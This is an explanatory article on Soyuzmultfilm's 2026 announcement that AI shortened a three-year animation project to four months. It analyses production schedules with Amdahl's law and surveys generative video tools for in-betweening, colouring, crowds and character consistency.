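# How Soyuzmultfilm used AI to cut a three-year animation project to four months

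## What did Soyuzmultfilm announce in October 2026?

In October 2026 the state-owned Russian animation studio Soyuzmultfilm announced that artificial intelligence had let it shorten three years of work on a new project to four months. Moscow 24's *«Союзмультфильм» сократил трехлетнюю работу до четырех месяцев благодаря ИИ* (2026), published on 14 October, described the project as a coming screen adaptation of books by the writer Yulia Ivanova. The studio has worked in Moscow since 1936, and its best-known cartoons include *Hedgehog in the Fog* and *Nu, pogodi!*.

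The Russian verb *сократил* ("cut") is in the past tense and marks a completed action, so the studio had already made the saving by October; it was not a target for later films. The phrase for what was cut, *трехлетняя работа*, means "three-year work". *Работа* is as broad as the English word "work", so it could mean making a whole film from script to finished picture, or one long job within the production, such as animating the characters or designing their world.

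If AI shortened the work to four months, the three-year figure must describe how long it would have taken without AI. A studio can get such a figure from a schedule it drew up for the film beforehand, or estimate it from experience with similar films. The schedule is the more reliable baseline because it is based on a known script and number of shots. An estimate from experience can be unintentionally too high, because the person making it already knows how well the new method did.

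Both numbers are most naturally read as calendar time, meaning the months from the start of the work to its end, however many people do it. On that reading, the studio went from 36 months to 4, a ninth of the original. The film did not necessarily need only a ninth of the labour, since forty people working for four months put in more work than four people working for three years.

### What the "AI" in the headline refers to

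In film production the term now mostly refers to generative models, AI systems that produce new images, video, sound or text from a description or example material. Engineers make one by training a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable settings, on an enormous number of examples. In diffusion, a common method for pictures, they add random noise to each training picture and adjust the network until it can estimate the noise and subtract it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it over a series of steps, while a written description, a sketch or a reference picture of a character guides each step. The result is a new image that follows patterns in the training examples, though a model occasionally reproduces one of them closely. A video model is a generative model that produces moving images, often starting from a drawing or a single frame.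 Producing video is harder because a face or a costume must stay the same from one frame to the next. Generative models appeal to animation studios because an artist can get a picture in minutes that would have taken hours to paint, and can easily discard it and ask for another.

### The film and the books

The project is very probably *Тайны Чароводья* ("Secrets of Charovodye"). Yuliana Slashcheva, the chair of Soyuzmultfilm's board, discussed the studio's plans in an interview on 10 June 2026, which Mamrov reported in *Парки, игровое кино и мерч*. The studio was then working on two full-length films, *Secrets of Charovodye* and *Malusha and the Enchanted Prince*, both adapted from books by Russian writers. According to the bookseller Karusel Books' *Secrets of Enchantment. Book 1*, Yulia Ivanova wrote the Charovodye books ("Enchantment" is the shop's translation of Charovodye, the land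 where the story takes place). Moscow 24's statement that the project adapts "books", in the plural, also fits, because Charovodye is a series.

This is still an inference from a matching name, and the name is common. Archipelag Publishing, for example, lists a Yulia Ivanova who writes fiction and educational books for children and teaches at an online school of writing and screenwriting. She may or may not be the same person. But the identification would be wrong only if the studio, which had one Ivanova adaptation in production in June, had a second by October, and that seems unlikely.

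If the film is *Secrets of Charovodye*, the dates help to narrow down what the four months cover. The studio was already working on it on 10 June, 126 days, or slightly more than four months, before the announcement on 14 October. If the film was still unfinished at the announcement, the studio had already spent more than four months on it, so the figure can only describe one part of the production. If the film was complete and awaiting release, the whole production could have taken four months, provided that it began no earlier than February and ended no later than mid-October. Moscow 24 wrote about the adaptation in the future tense, which points slightly towards an unfinished film, but this is weak evidence because journalists write that way about any film that has not yet reached cinemas.

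The books are children's fantasy set in Charovodye, seven islands where magic comes from living stones called charonites and riders on winged dragons guard the sky. The heroine, Elda, lives in a secluded castle and does not know that her mother left her a ghostly stone with three living sparks inside. According to *Так вот вы какие, чародеи, изобретатели волшебной палочки*, a review on the site of the bookseller Karusel Books, Elda's parents disappeared years ago, she gets on badly with her aunt and cousin, and everyone assumes that she has no magical ability. Like every child in Charovodye, she must still sit the entrance exams for the Higher School. A candidate needs to pass only the last test, in which one of the stones asleep in the Rock Garden must wake up for the child. The reviewer admits that the influence of Harry Potter is obvious but finds the world independent and consistent.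 The publisher recommends the books for ages 10 to 14, and the reviewer would start at eight.

The series has at least three volumes. The first has 416 pages, and the third, which the shop sells as *Secrets of Enchantment. Lair of the Exiled. Book 3*, has 368. In the third, Elda goes to the hidden refuge of a banished group, where she finds her parents and has to choose between giving up her stone and defying them. Anyone adapting the books has a lot to draw. The review mentions detailed descriptions of clothes, jewellery and hairstyles, a medieval European city with narrow streets and taverns, and folds in space that release ghostly things. The third book also has water dragons and visual illusions. This makes the series a much harder test of a new production method than a story with two characters in one room would have been.

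The film may have had a head start, however. Ivanova created the series with Tatyana Petrovska, an animator who also illustrated it, so pictures of the characters and their world existed before the studio began. If the studio based its designs on them, some of the slow early design work was already done, and AI doesn't account for that part of the time saved. The pictures would also be good examples for a generative model to use in producing more images in the same style.

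### The studio

*«Союзмультфильм»* (Zolotova, 2026) traces the founding of Soyuzmultfilm to Walt Disney's influence. Disney's *Three Little Pigs* and other cartoons took third prize at the 1935 Moscow film festival, and Soviet officials, who wanted similar cartoons of their own, founded the studio on 10 June 1936. It was called Soyuzdetmultfilm until 1937, when it dropped *det*, for "children's". Its first cartoon, *It's Hot in Africa*, is a black-and-white musical comedy in which a monkey fetches ice cream from the North Pole. The animators borrowed Disney's rounded, rubbery style and his production line, in which artists draw the characters on transparent celluloid and lay the sheets over a painted background. This saves a lot of drawing because nobody has to repeat the background for every frame. The studio has used labour-saving techniques since that first film, and it developed its own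 style later.

That style took shape after the war. During the war, the studio had turned to propaganda and moved some of its staff to Samarkand. It finished its first full-length film, *The Lost Letter*, in 1945, and won its first major international award, a bronze at Venice, in 1947. From 1954, its puppet film department trained several of the directors who later made the studio famous, including Roman Kachanov (the *Cheburashka* films) and Yuri Norstein (*Hedgehog in the Fog*). Lev Atamanov's *The Snow Queen* inspired the Japanese director Hayao Miyazaki. By the end of the 1960s, the studio had also released *The Bremen Town Musicians*, its own *Winnie-the-Pooh* and the first episode of *Nu, pogodi!*.

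The studio then went into a long decline, which Slashcheva dates from 1985 to 2017 in an interview for its ninetieth anniversary, reported by Kashevarova in *В «Союзмультфильме» рассказали, что отличает их анимацию от зарубежной*. The studio was not ready for the market economy that followed perestroika, the Soviet reform programme of the late 1980s. Production shrank and many of the studio's masters left. Slashcheva now considers Soyuzmultfilm the leader of the Russian animation market again. She chairs the studio's board, so her claim needs outside support, and the list of current projects provides some.

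In June Slashcheva promised new episodes of *Prostokvashino* and *Cheburashka* and a new series for the youngest viewers, *Kroshki*, in which the studio's famous characters appear as small children. The studio had also just started to make live-action family films on its own after five years of working with partners. *Malusha* is due in cinemas in August 2027, according to Moscow 24's *Мультфильм «Малуша и заколдованный царевич» выйдет в прокат в августе 2027 года* (2026). Sergei Merinov's clay-animated feature *Mad Planet*, about two cosmonauts of the thirty-first century who explore artificial planets, should follow in the same year. The film will combine clay with computer animation, and the studio's general producer, Yulia Osetinskaya, wants to keep the feeling of a physical world that one could touch, as the Moskva news agency reported in *«Союзмультфильм» выпустит пластилиновый фильм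 «Безумная планета» в 2027 году*. The studio is therefore keeping some of its slow methods, but with this many productions under way at once, it has good reason to want shorter schedules for some of them.

Slashcheva leads the studio with its general director, Boris Mashkovtsev. In April 2026 she said that all of the studio's production would become a hybrid of traditional techniques and AI. A day later the studio said it would use AI only for routine tasks. *«Союзмультфильм» ограничит применение ИИ производственной рутиной* (Sukhorukov, 2026) treats this as in effect a denial of her statement. After the October announcement, Mashkovtsev called AI an integral part of filmmaking, according to RT's *Глава «Союзмультфильма» Машковцев* (27 October 2026). A week later he said AI should become an ordinary tool of film production, according to AiF's *Директор «Союзмультфильма» Машковцев высказался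 о будущем ИИ в кино* (2026).

A saving of 32 months fits easily with Slashcheva's hybrid. It fits the narrower rule only if routine tasks take up most of the time spent making an animated film.

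## Why does an animated film take years, and what does a ninefold cut require?

An animated film takes years because people have to make everything in it, and many of them have to wait for others to finish. A live-action camera can record a street, an actor and the evening light in one take, but an animation studio has to design the street, build it, move a character through it and light it as separate jobs, usually done by different people.

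Pixar's *Toy Story* (1995), the first full-length computer-animated film, reached American cinemas 34 months after Disney, which financed it, approved the script in January 1993. That is almost as long as the three years that Soyuzmultfilm started from. About 110 people worked on the film. Computers have become thousands of times faster since then, but large studios still need years for a feature, partly because they have used the extra power to make more detailed pictures. By May 2026, Oleg Kuzovkov, the creator of *Masha and the Bear*, had a first feature in pre-production. His new company expected to finish it by the end of 2028, more than two and a half years later, according to The Toy Book's *Masha & The Bear*.

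### From script to sound

A feature begins with a script, which typically takes one writer or a small group six months to a year. A page of script makes roughly a minute of film, so adapting a 416-page novel like the first Charovodye book means fitting it into about 90 pages, and most of the work is deciding what to leave out.

Designers then decide how the characters, costumes and places will look, which can take most of another year. For *Malusha and the Enchanted Prince*, Soyuzmultfilm's artists studied more than three thousand reference pictures of buildings, clothes, ornaments and weapons from early Russia. They also visited the wooden churches of Suzdal and the house of the painter Viktor Vasnetsov, as the newspaper *Kultura* reported in *Стала известна дата выхода в прокат полнометражного мультфильма «Малуша и заколдованный царевич»* (2026).

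Meanwhile, story artists draw the storyboard, which shows the whole film in still sketches, with at least one for each shot. An editor times the sketches against temporary voices so that the director can watch a crude version of the film before anyone animates it. This often takes about a year, because the artists redraw scenes that don't work. Mistakes are easiest to fix at this stage, but fixing them can still take months. In November 1993 Disney's executives watched the sketched version of *Toy Story*, found its hero Woody thoroughly unpleasant and stopped production. The rewrite took about three months.

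The actors usually record their lines before the animation starts, because the animators time each mouth movement and gesture to the voice. A session lasts a few hours, but the recording can take a year or more because the actors have other jobs and have to come back whenever the writers change a scene.

In a three-dimensional film, modellers build every character and object on a computer, and riggers add the controls that move them. This work can take months for a main character and a day for a simple prop. Woody in *Toy Story* had 723 controls, 58 of them for his mouth. In a drawn film, the equivalent step is layout, in which artists plan each shot's background and the characters' positions in it. Crowds are a problem in any technique. A recent cartoon about the Nizhny Novgorod militia needed more than two hundred background figures. Zhanna Tsybryaeva, who runs a clay-animation studio in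 the city, said in VSE42's *Пластилин против нейросетей* (2026) that sculpting each one by hand would make a single short film take years. If each figure took three working days, one sculptor would need 600 working days to make two hundred, which is more than two years.

Animation is usually the largest job. The animators first make the keyframes, the drawings or poses that define the important moments of a movement, and then they or their assistants fill the gaps with in-betweens. A film shows 24 frames a second, and *Toy Story* has 114,240 of them. A Pixar animator took about a week to match the characters' mouths and faces to the voices in eight seconds of film. If all 77 minutes had needed that much work, they would have taken one person eleven years. A full crew typically animates a feature in about a year.

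Lighting artists work a few weeks behind the animators, placing virtual lights in each shot the animators finish. In a drawn film, colourists paint the characters instead. One shot takes a few days, and most of this work overlaps with the animation.

Rendering, the computation that turns a three-dimensional scene into finished frames, took about 800,000 machine-hours for *Toy Story*, or seven hours a frame. Each frame can be rendered independently, so a studio can finish sooner by adding machines. A hundred such machines would need eleven months, and a thousand would need five weeks. By 2021, Soyuzmultfilm was already producing the feature *The Golden Beehive* with Unreal Engine, according to Kidscreen's *SMF Animation makes a move into features* (2021). Unreal is video game software, built to render each frame in a fraction of a second. If the studio's three-year baseline assumed tools like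 this, rendering was only a small part of it, and AI could save little time there.

Compositors then combine the characters, backgrounds and effects of each shot into one picture, which takes hours or days per shot. Sound editors add footsteps and wind, a composer writes the music, and a mixer balances it all with the voices. The sound takes two to four months. Much of this work can start early with a rough version of the film, but the final mix can't start until the editor stops changing the length of shots.

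### The *Malusha* schedule

*Malusha* is the closest comparison, because the same studio was making it in the same summer as its Ivanova adaptation. By 10 June 2026 the artists had done their research and the team had written its own software for "painterly 3D", a technique that makes computer animation resemble Russian paintings and that no Russian feature had used before. Moscow 24 reported on 17 July that the band The Hatters would voice the film's house spirits (*Группа The Hatters озвучит домовых в мультфильме «Малуша и Заколдованный Царевич»*, 2026). The future tense suggests that the band had not finished recording. If so, the animators either had yet to animate those characters' dialogue or were working to temporary voices. The film premieres on 19 August 2027.

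More than fourteen months separate the June announcement from the premiere, and the script, the designs and the new software came before that. Some of those months may not be production time, since a distributor may hold a finished film for a favourable release date, and 19 August falls in the Russian school holidays. New software also takes time that a second film in the same style would not need. Still, if only four months of work had remained in June, the studio could have finished *Malusha* in October 2026. It chose a premiere date ten months later, which suggests that it did not expect to make every film as fast as its Ivanova project.

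### Calendar time, person-months and the critical path

A schedule measures calendar time, whereas a budget depends more on person-months, the number of people multiplied by the months each one works. If all 110 people on *Toy Story* had worked for the full 34 months, the film would have taken 3,740 person-months. The actual total was lower because many of them joined late or left early. Pixar would have needed 935 people to do 3,740 person-months of work in four months.

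Calendar time can be a poor guide to how many person-months a film takes. Yuri Norstein, the director of *Hedgehog in the Fog*, started *The Overcoat* in 1981 with his wife, the artist Francheska Yarbusova, and a handful of colleagues. By 2004 they had completed about 25 minutes. A large studio might put more person-months into a feature in one year than they did in 23. Calendar time also includes months in which little happens because the money has run out. On 17 July 2026, thirteen animated features applied to Russia's state Cinema Fund for additional money. Most were already in active production, according to ProfiCinema's *Питчинг Фонда кино* (2026). A producer in that position may have to slow down until the Fund decides.

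Adding people shortens a schedule only when they can work in parallel. Fifty animators can work on fifty shots at once, but they can't start until the characters have been created, and a second composer doesn't halve the time it takes to write a theme. Planners therefore look for the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must be done one after another, because it sets the shortest possible schedule. Saving time on other tasks doesn't finish the film any sooner.

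Suppose a film's animation takes ten months and its backgrounds take eight. Both start when the storyboard is ready, and the compositors need both. The animation is on the critical path, and the backgrounds have two months to spare. If a generative model cuts the backgrounds to one month, it saves the artists seven months of work, but the film is finished on the same day as before. If the tools cut only the animation to one month, the film is finished two months sooner, because the compositors still have to wait for the backgrounds. If both are cut to one month, the film is finished nine months sooner.

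Russian filmmakers most often describe using AI for backgrounds, crowds, secondary characters and routine operations, according to Lenta.ru's *Российские кинематографисты рассказали об использовании ИИ для ускорения производства* (2026). These tasks can take a lot of labour, so using AI for them could cut a film's cost substantially, but it would barely change the release date if nobody was waiting for them to be finished. To go from 36 months to 4, the studio had to shorten nearly every task that other people were waiting for, including those that became bottlenecks as other tasks got shorter.

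### The arithmetic of a ninefold cut

How much of the schedule did AI have to speed up? Call the length of the old schedule 1. A share *p* of it, measured along the critical path, becomes *s* times faster, and the rest stays as it was. The new schedule is then

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the parts of a computation that have to run one after another limit what extra processors can achieve. It works just as well for a film crew. For a ninefold cut the expression has to equal 1/9, which gives

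*s* = *p* / (*p* − 8/9)

The formula has no solution unless *p* is greater than 8/9, or about 89%. If *p* were exactly 8/9, AI could speed up 32 of the original 36 months of work. The other 4 months would fill the entire new schedule, so the work that once took 32 months would have to take no time at all.

| Share of the schedule sped up | Months that stay as they were | Months left for everything else | Speed-up needed |
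|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 9 times |
| 98% | 0.7 | 3.3 | 10.8 times |
| 95% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 15.5 times |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.4 | 81 times |
| 85% | 5.4 | none | impossible |

The required speed rises steeply near the limit. If the share of work that is sped up falls from 95% to 90%, less than two more months of work stay at the old speed, but the tools have to be five times as fast to make up for it. At 90%, the crew would have to do more than 32 months of work in 12 days. A ninefold cut therefore means that almost nothing on the critical path continued at its old pace.

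Sukhorukov reported that the studio promised in April to use AI only for routine production tasks. If the studio kept that promise and AI alone made the difference, those tasks must have taken more than 32 of the 36 months. That is hard to believe of a complete film, which also needs writing, design and acting, but much easier to believe of one long stage, such as filling in-betweens or painting backgrounds.

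AI may not have supplied the whole speed-up. In the 95% case, a studio that doubled its crew would need tools that made each person about 7.8 times as fast, instead of 15.5, provided the work divides evenly. The four-month figure therefore can't show how much faster each artist became unless we also know the size of the team under both schedules.

The ninefold speed-up is also an average, and one slow stage can prevent it. If animation takes 10 of the 36 months and the tools make it four times faster, an excellent result by any earlier standard, it would still take two and a half months. The other 26 months of work would have to fit into the remaining month and a half, at more than seventeen times the old speed.

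### Writing, voices and review

Some of the hardest stages to speed up depend on people making decisions. If six of the 36 months went to writing, the script alone would take longer than the new four-month schedule at the writers' usual pace. In that case, the studio must have written it much faster, written it alongside other work, or finished it before the four months began.

An early script is the most likely of these, partly because of how Russia funds films. The producer Alyona Sycheva explains in *Не только про зайчиков*, an article for the trade site Film Pro, that a Ministry of Culture subsidy obliges a studio to follow an approved script and deliver the film by a declared deadline. A film funded this way has a script before the subsidised production starts. Generative models can draft dialogue quickly, but even the makers of AI series may not want to use them for that. Karen Sakhinov,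 who directed one such series, still has people write the scripts, according to Film Pro's *От промпта до премьеры*.

Voice recording is easier to fit into the schedule because it takes little studio time. If fifteen actors each needed three sessions, one studio could record all 45 in less than five weeks at two sessions a day. The crew could design the film's world during the same weeks. Sakhinov's series grew out of an experiment with AI lip-sync, which fits a character's mouth to recorded speech. With a tool like that, animators don't have to wait for the final recording, so it need not delay the film. Without it, one busy actor could hold up every scene in which his character speaks.

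Review is the tightest constraint, though it is hard to notice on an ordinary schedule because the crew works on other shots while the director reviews each one several times and asks for changes. *Toy Story* has 1,561 shots. If a director reviews each shot three times, for ten minutes each time, the reviews take 780 hours. That is about an hour every working day over three years, but nine hours every working day over four months, which leaves no time for the actors or the music.

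Generative models can make this worse, because artists may need many attempts to get one usable shot and somebody has to look at the failures. Assistants can reject the obvious ones. A studio can also accept more shots at the first viewing, or give parts of the film to several directors, though this may make the film less consistent. But it doesn't have time to change the story halfway through, because a rewrite as long as the one on *Toy Story* would take three of the four months.

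## How can AI shorten the making of an animated film?

AI shortens an animated production mainly by turning a few drawings into finished pictures, so artists have less to draw, paint and animate by hand. The methods are available to any studio, and most rely on the same kind of video model. Using AI for in-betweens, colouring and crowds would best fit Soyuzmultfilm's promise to use it only for routine tasks.

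### How a video model makes a shot

Video contains too many pixels for a model to process directly, so an encoder network first compresses each clip into a much smaller grid of numbers, called latents. A decoder later turns latents back into pictures. Wan 2.1, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shrinks each frame to an eighth of its height and width and packs roughly four frames into one.

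Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SketchKeyAnime*, describe how diffusion works on these latents in Stable Video Diffusion, the open model on which they built their own animation system. Let *z*₀ be the latents of a real clip and *ε* random noise of the same size. During training, the engineers mix the two:

*z*<sub>τ</sub> = α<sub>τ</sub> *z*₀ + σ<sub>τ</sub> *ε*

The factors α and σ set how much picture and noise the mixture contains at noise level τ. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and guiding information, such as a reference image, and estimates the clean clip *z*₀. Engineers adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the real clip.

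The trained network's first estimate of a new shot is only a blur, so the program removes the noise in steps. The overall composition and movement emerge in the early steps, and the lines and textures in the later ones.

The frames match each other because of attention, a calculation that sets how strongly each small patch of the clip influences every other patch, including patches in other frames. This helps a red scarf stay red from frame to frame. Attention also takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons between patches grows with the square of the number of patches. A clip twice as long needs four times as many comparisons, and doubling both the width and the height needs sixteen times as many. Engineers can skip some comparisons, but this growth is the main reason long clips and high resolution came late.

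Text guides the process through attention too. A language network converts the description into numbers, and each patch of the video draws on them. Many models also run every step twice, with and without the text, and exaggerate the difference:

estimate = without text + *w* × (with text − without text)

A larger *w* makes the shot follow the description more closely but usually reduces variety. Tencent HY Team's *AniMatrix* (2026), which presents a video model for Japanese-style animation, uses a default of 5 for text.

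A reference image gives much tighter control than text. Stable Video Diffusion feeds a summary of the image's content into the network through attention. It also feeds in the image's latents alongside the noisy latents of the video, which gives the network the exact shapes and colours. A keyframe must also be tied to a specific point in the video. *ToonComposer* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) gives each sketch the same position code as the frame it should control, so a sketch for frame 40 affects frame 40 most directly. The artist can adjust how closely the result follows the sketch, and the model fills in the frames without sketches.

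### Designs and backgrounds

An artist can give an image model a description, a rough sketch or reference pictures and get back dozens of costume or creature designs within an hour. But a jacket may button on the left in one picture and on the right in the next, and nobody has yet decided what the character looks like from behind. A designer still has to draw the character sheet, which shows the figure from every side, and remove details that would be tedious to repeat in thousands of frames.

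Backgrounds are among the easiest parts of an animated film to generate because most of them don't move. The artist supplies a perspective sketch and a finished painting in the film's style, and the model returns a painted street or forest. Someone then has to correct the perspective and the direction of the light, and separate the picture into layers so a character can walk behind a tree.

The second view of a room is harder because the model has to invent the opposite wall when the camera turns around, and the next time it may put the door somewhere else. One solution is to build the room as a plain grey 3D model and use a view of it from each camera position as a guide. Seedance 2.5, a video model that the Chinese company ByteDance released in July 2026, accepts such "clay renders" as references, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026).

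### In-betweens and colour

Older in-betweening programs follow each point from one keyframe to the next and place it partway along. This works if an arm moves slightly. But if a girl turns her head, the second drawing may show an ear that the first one doesn't, so the program has no matching points to follow for the ear. Large areas of flat colour also give it few points to match.

ToonCrafter (2024) instead used a video model that had learned movement from ordinary footage, which its developers adapted to cartoons. *Neural Controlled Directional Frame Generation for Sprite Animation* (2026) calls ToonCrafter a landmark. But it needed coloured pictures for the first and last frames, and made only 16 frames at a time. AniDoc (2024) coloured line drawings to match a picture of the character, but it needed a drawing for every frame.

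ToonComposer combines in-betweening and colouring. The artist supplies one coloured frame and at least one sketch of a later moment, and the model generates all the frames in between, in colour. Its developers trained it on 37,000 cartoon clips, using sketches that software had extracted from the frames in several drawing styles. For the test, they also collected 30 scenes with sketches by professional artists. When 47 people compared the results of four systems, they chose ToonComposer's as the best-looking 71% of the time, ToonCrafter's 17% and AniDoc's 4%. They chose ToonComposer's for motion 69% of the time. AniDoc was at a disadvantage because it had to colour in-between drawings made by ToonCrafter, including their mistakes. The comparison is therefore better evidence about turning a few sketches into finished frames than about colouring alone.

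SketchKeyAnime, from June 2026, also works from one coloured picture and a few sketches. These can conflict, because the picture fixes how the character looks while the sketches put her in a different pose, so the network learns how much weight to give the sketches. On a collection of hand-drawn animation, its frames deviated 31.9% less from the intended lines than those of the best competing system. A standard measure of overall video quality improved by only 9.5%, so the main advance was in control over the drawing.

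An animator still has to repair broken lines, ghostly double edges and hands that change shape. The timing may also need work, because video models tend to make movement even, whereas cartoon characters hang in the air before they fall or hold a pose for a joke. Extra sketches help. In one ToonComposer example, an old man only turned around when the model had one sketch, but he picked up a fruit first when it had a second sketch in the middle. The model can also fill blank areas incorrectly. It turned an undrawn part of a train into a flat blue surface until the user marked the area for it to fill in.

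If a studio already has all the line drawings, it may prefer a method that works like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program. The artist supplies the drawings and a coloured example, and the software matches each enclosed area to the same part of the character in the example. It then fills the area with one exact colour from the film's palette. *PeCA* (2026) improves this kind of colouring for animated video. Unlike a video model, the paint-bucket method leaves the lines untouched, and an artist can fix a wrongly coloured sleeve with one click. Gaps in the lines still need attention because they join areas that should be separate.

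### Moving shots, speech and crowds

In image-to-video generation, the artist supplies a finished first frame and describes the action, and the model generates the whole shot. This saves the most drawing because the artist doesn't need to draw later keyframes. It also leaves most of the acting to the model, and a model trained on real footage may make cartoon movement too realistic.

With the AniMatrix model, the artist writes a description and chooses settings for style, motion, camera and effects. The developers first trained the model on nearly realistic movement, then on increasingly exaggerated clips. They also used professional animators' preferences to teach it to tell a deliberately stretched body from a broken drawing.

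Fifteen animation professionals scored AniMatrix's results for 500 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, with three rating each clip. AniMatrix scored 3.81 for motion, against 3.26 for ByteDance's Seedance-Pro 1.0 and 3.05 for Wan 2.2. It also followed instructions best (3.82 against 3.12 and 2.93), but did no better than Seedance-Pro at avoiding unintended distortion (3.82 against 3.84). ByteDance had already released the stronger Seedance 2.0 by then, so the test doesn't show that AniMatrix leads today's tools. More than 60 studios have used AniMatrix on over 100 projects.

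A studio can also supply the movement as video. An actor performs the scene, or an animator roughly animates a simple computer figure, and a model such as the one in *Diffutoon-2* (2026) redraws the footage as a cartoon. This gives the director more control over timing, but an actor's movements are realistic, so an animator still has to exaggerate them.

To make a character speak, the artist gives the model a voice recording and a picture or clip of the character, and the model generates matching lip movements. Seedance 2.0 could already generate lip-synced dialogue in several languages, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. For a drawn character, someone has to check that the mouth keeps the film's style and that the model hasn't added realistic teeth. Beyond the lip movements, the eyes and shoulders have to match the emotion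 in the voice.

Crowds are a good use of AI because the audience rarely looks at one figure for long. The artist supplies a few approved costumes and a plan of where people stand, and an image model generates many variations, which a video model can animate. VSE42 reported that in the cartoon about the Nizhny Novgorod militia, AI helped make the crowd while artists made the main characters by hand. Someone must check for repeated faces, merged bodies and, in a historical film, clothes from the wrong century. If each group is on its own layer, the artist can replace a bad figure without changing the others.

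### Keeping a character the same

Video models still have the most trouble keeping characters consistent across the hundreds of shots in a feature film. Each generation starts from new noise, and a description such as "a girl with red hair" fits countless faces. A Hangzhou company trying to make an AI feature for cinemas had only about 20 minutes of it after half a year. Cao Yun, who works there, explained in TMTPost's *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？* (2026) that a shot could look good by itself but not match the dozens of shots around it.

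The simplest way to keep a character consistent across shots is to make the first frame of every shot from the same character sheet and then animate it. But as *Mise-en-Video* (2026) points out, this guarantees consistency only in the first frames. When a character turns around, the model has to generate the back of her coat, which may look different in each shot.

Studios can also train a model on the film's own drawings. Retraining the whole network would be expensive, so engineers usually add a low-rank adapter. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, *W*. The engineers leave *W* alone and train two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product they add to it:

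*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. With a thickness of 24, *B* and *A* together contain 240,000, just under 1% as many. A few dozen good drawings can be enough to teach the model a character's face and the film's style. ToonComposer's adapter works only within individual frames, so the model can learn how cartoons look without losing what it learned about movement from real video.

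An adapter can reproduce the girl's face, but it doesn't track changes in the story, such as her losing her hat two scenes ago. *CaT-Movie* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to write a storyboard that lists the characters, places, clothes and objects in each shot. Ordinary software carries changes forward, so if she takes off her coat in shot 4, the description of shot 5 leaves it out. The software also picks an earlier frame that shows each character clearly and gives it to the video model as a reference, because always using the latest frame would let small errors build up from shot to shot.

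The researchers tested CaT-Movie on 92 short stories of six to twelve shots each. Returning characters matched their first appearance in 65% of the checks, against 23% when the same underlying model made each shot separately. Objects matched in 50% and places in 63%. A rival system, StoryMem, reached 63% on characters, but often by repeating the previous camera angle. It carried out only 72% of the planned changes of view, compared with 97% for CaT-Movie. The stories came from existing films, not specifically cartoons, and the video model was fairly small, so a studio with a larger model and its own adapter could do better. Even so, if characters failed to match about one time in three, a feature would need a great deal of checking and repair.

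Cartoon characters pose a further difficulty because they have to behave consistently as well as look the same. A character who fights with a sword, for example, shouldn't switch to punching. *AnimationBench* (2026) tested eight video models on both. Seedance 2.0 preserved characters' appearance best, scoring about 76 out of 100, while the weakest model scored 34. The models often scored higher on behaviour and personality, where the top scores were 85 and 92.

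Good picture quality can hide continuity errors. In *PersonaShot*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 1,000 sequences with human characters and found that attractive videos often reset a character's physical state at a cut or suddenly changed their emotion. Another approach is to generate many shots together, so that the model's attention can link them directly. *Multi-Grid Post-Training for Long-Form Multi-Shot Video Generation* (2026) does this by arranging the shots in a grid, and its examples preserve characters and small background details even when unrelated shots come in between.

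### Changing one detail

If the director wants to change only the colour of a lamp in a shot, an artist working by hand can repaint the lamp. Changing the description and generating the shot again may also change the girl's walk, because every part of the picture influences the others during denoising. *Neural Controlled Directional Frame Generation for Sprite Animation* considers this random variation incompatible with production work that needs reproducible results.

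The main remedy is a mask that marks the lamp. At each step, the program restores the original video outside the mask, with the right amount of noise added. The model can then change only the lamp, though it still uses the surroundings to match the light. AniSora, an animation model that the Chinese video site Bilibili introduced in 2024, uses masks in space and time, so an artist can choose which areas and frames should move. Seedance 2.5 lets users edit a moment by its timestamp and supports green-screen work, which keeps the character and the background separate.

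Regenerating only a masked part of the image works best for a small object with a clear edge, because other changes affect areas outside the mask. A new lamp also changes the light on a character's face, and a different gesture affects everything the character touches afterwards. Keeping elements on separate layers is safer for a studio that expects many changes. The artist can also correct one frame by hand and use it as a keyframe to regenerate the few seconds around it.

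### Length and resolution

Clip length is no longer much of an obstacle for individual shots. Seedance 2.0 could generate up to 15 seconds at a time and Seedance 2.5 can generate 30, while the average shot in *Toy Story* lasts about three. Specialised tools make shorter clips. The longest example that ToonComposer's developers show has 69 frames, slightly less than three seconds of film. Seedance 2.5 can also extend its own clips to several minutes, though the characters' appearance then has more time to drift.

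Resolution has also improved quickly. Cinemas generally project pictures about 2,000 or 4,000 pixels wide. In ByteDance's editing app, Seedance 2.0 made pictures 480 or 720 pixels on the shorter side. In October 2026, ByteDance raised Seedance 2.5's limit from 1080p, close to the lower cinema standard, to 4K, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026). Studios can also enlarge smaller pictures with separate software. This often works well for cartoons, which have clear lines and even colours, but it can add false detail.

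The 4K version also stores 10 bits per colour instead of the usual 8, so each colour has 1,024 levels rather than 256. This reduces visible bands in an evening sky and leaves more room to adjust the colours later. The Chinese technology site ifanr recommends settling the camera angle and rhythm at 480p before generating the 4K version (*即梦 Seedance 2.5 大升级，AI 视频生成终于有了自己的 4K 生产线*, 2026). Cao's team had trouble with this method in August because the same description could give a noticeably different shot at a higher resolution, even after the team had approved the low-resolution version. The team lowered its target from 4K to 1080p.

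### The cost of repeated attempts

A shot is less likely to come out right when it has to satisfy several conditions at once. If the character, an object and the place matched independently at CaT-Movie's rates, all three would be right in about 20% of attempts, and an artist would need five attempts on average. The acting and the composition also have to be good, which raises the number of attempts further.

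AI could easily generate the clips for a 90-minute animated film within four months, even if most were discarded. For the first 22 minutes of the AI film *Hell Grind*, its makers generated more than 16,000 video clips and kept 253 shots, or about one for every 63 clips, according to TMTPost. At that rate, a 90-minute film made of 1,080 five-second shots would need about 68,000 clips. AniMatrix takes 57 seconds to make a five-second clip at 720p on a machine with eight graphics processors, so one machine would need 45 days to generate them all, and ten would need less than five days. Watching every clip once without a pause would take 94 hours, and comparing them and deciding what to change would take much longer.

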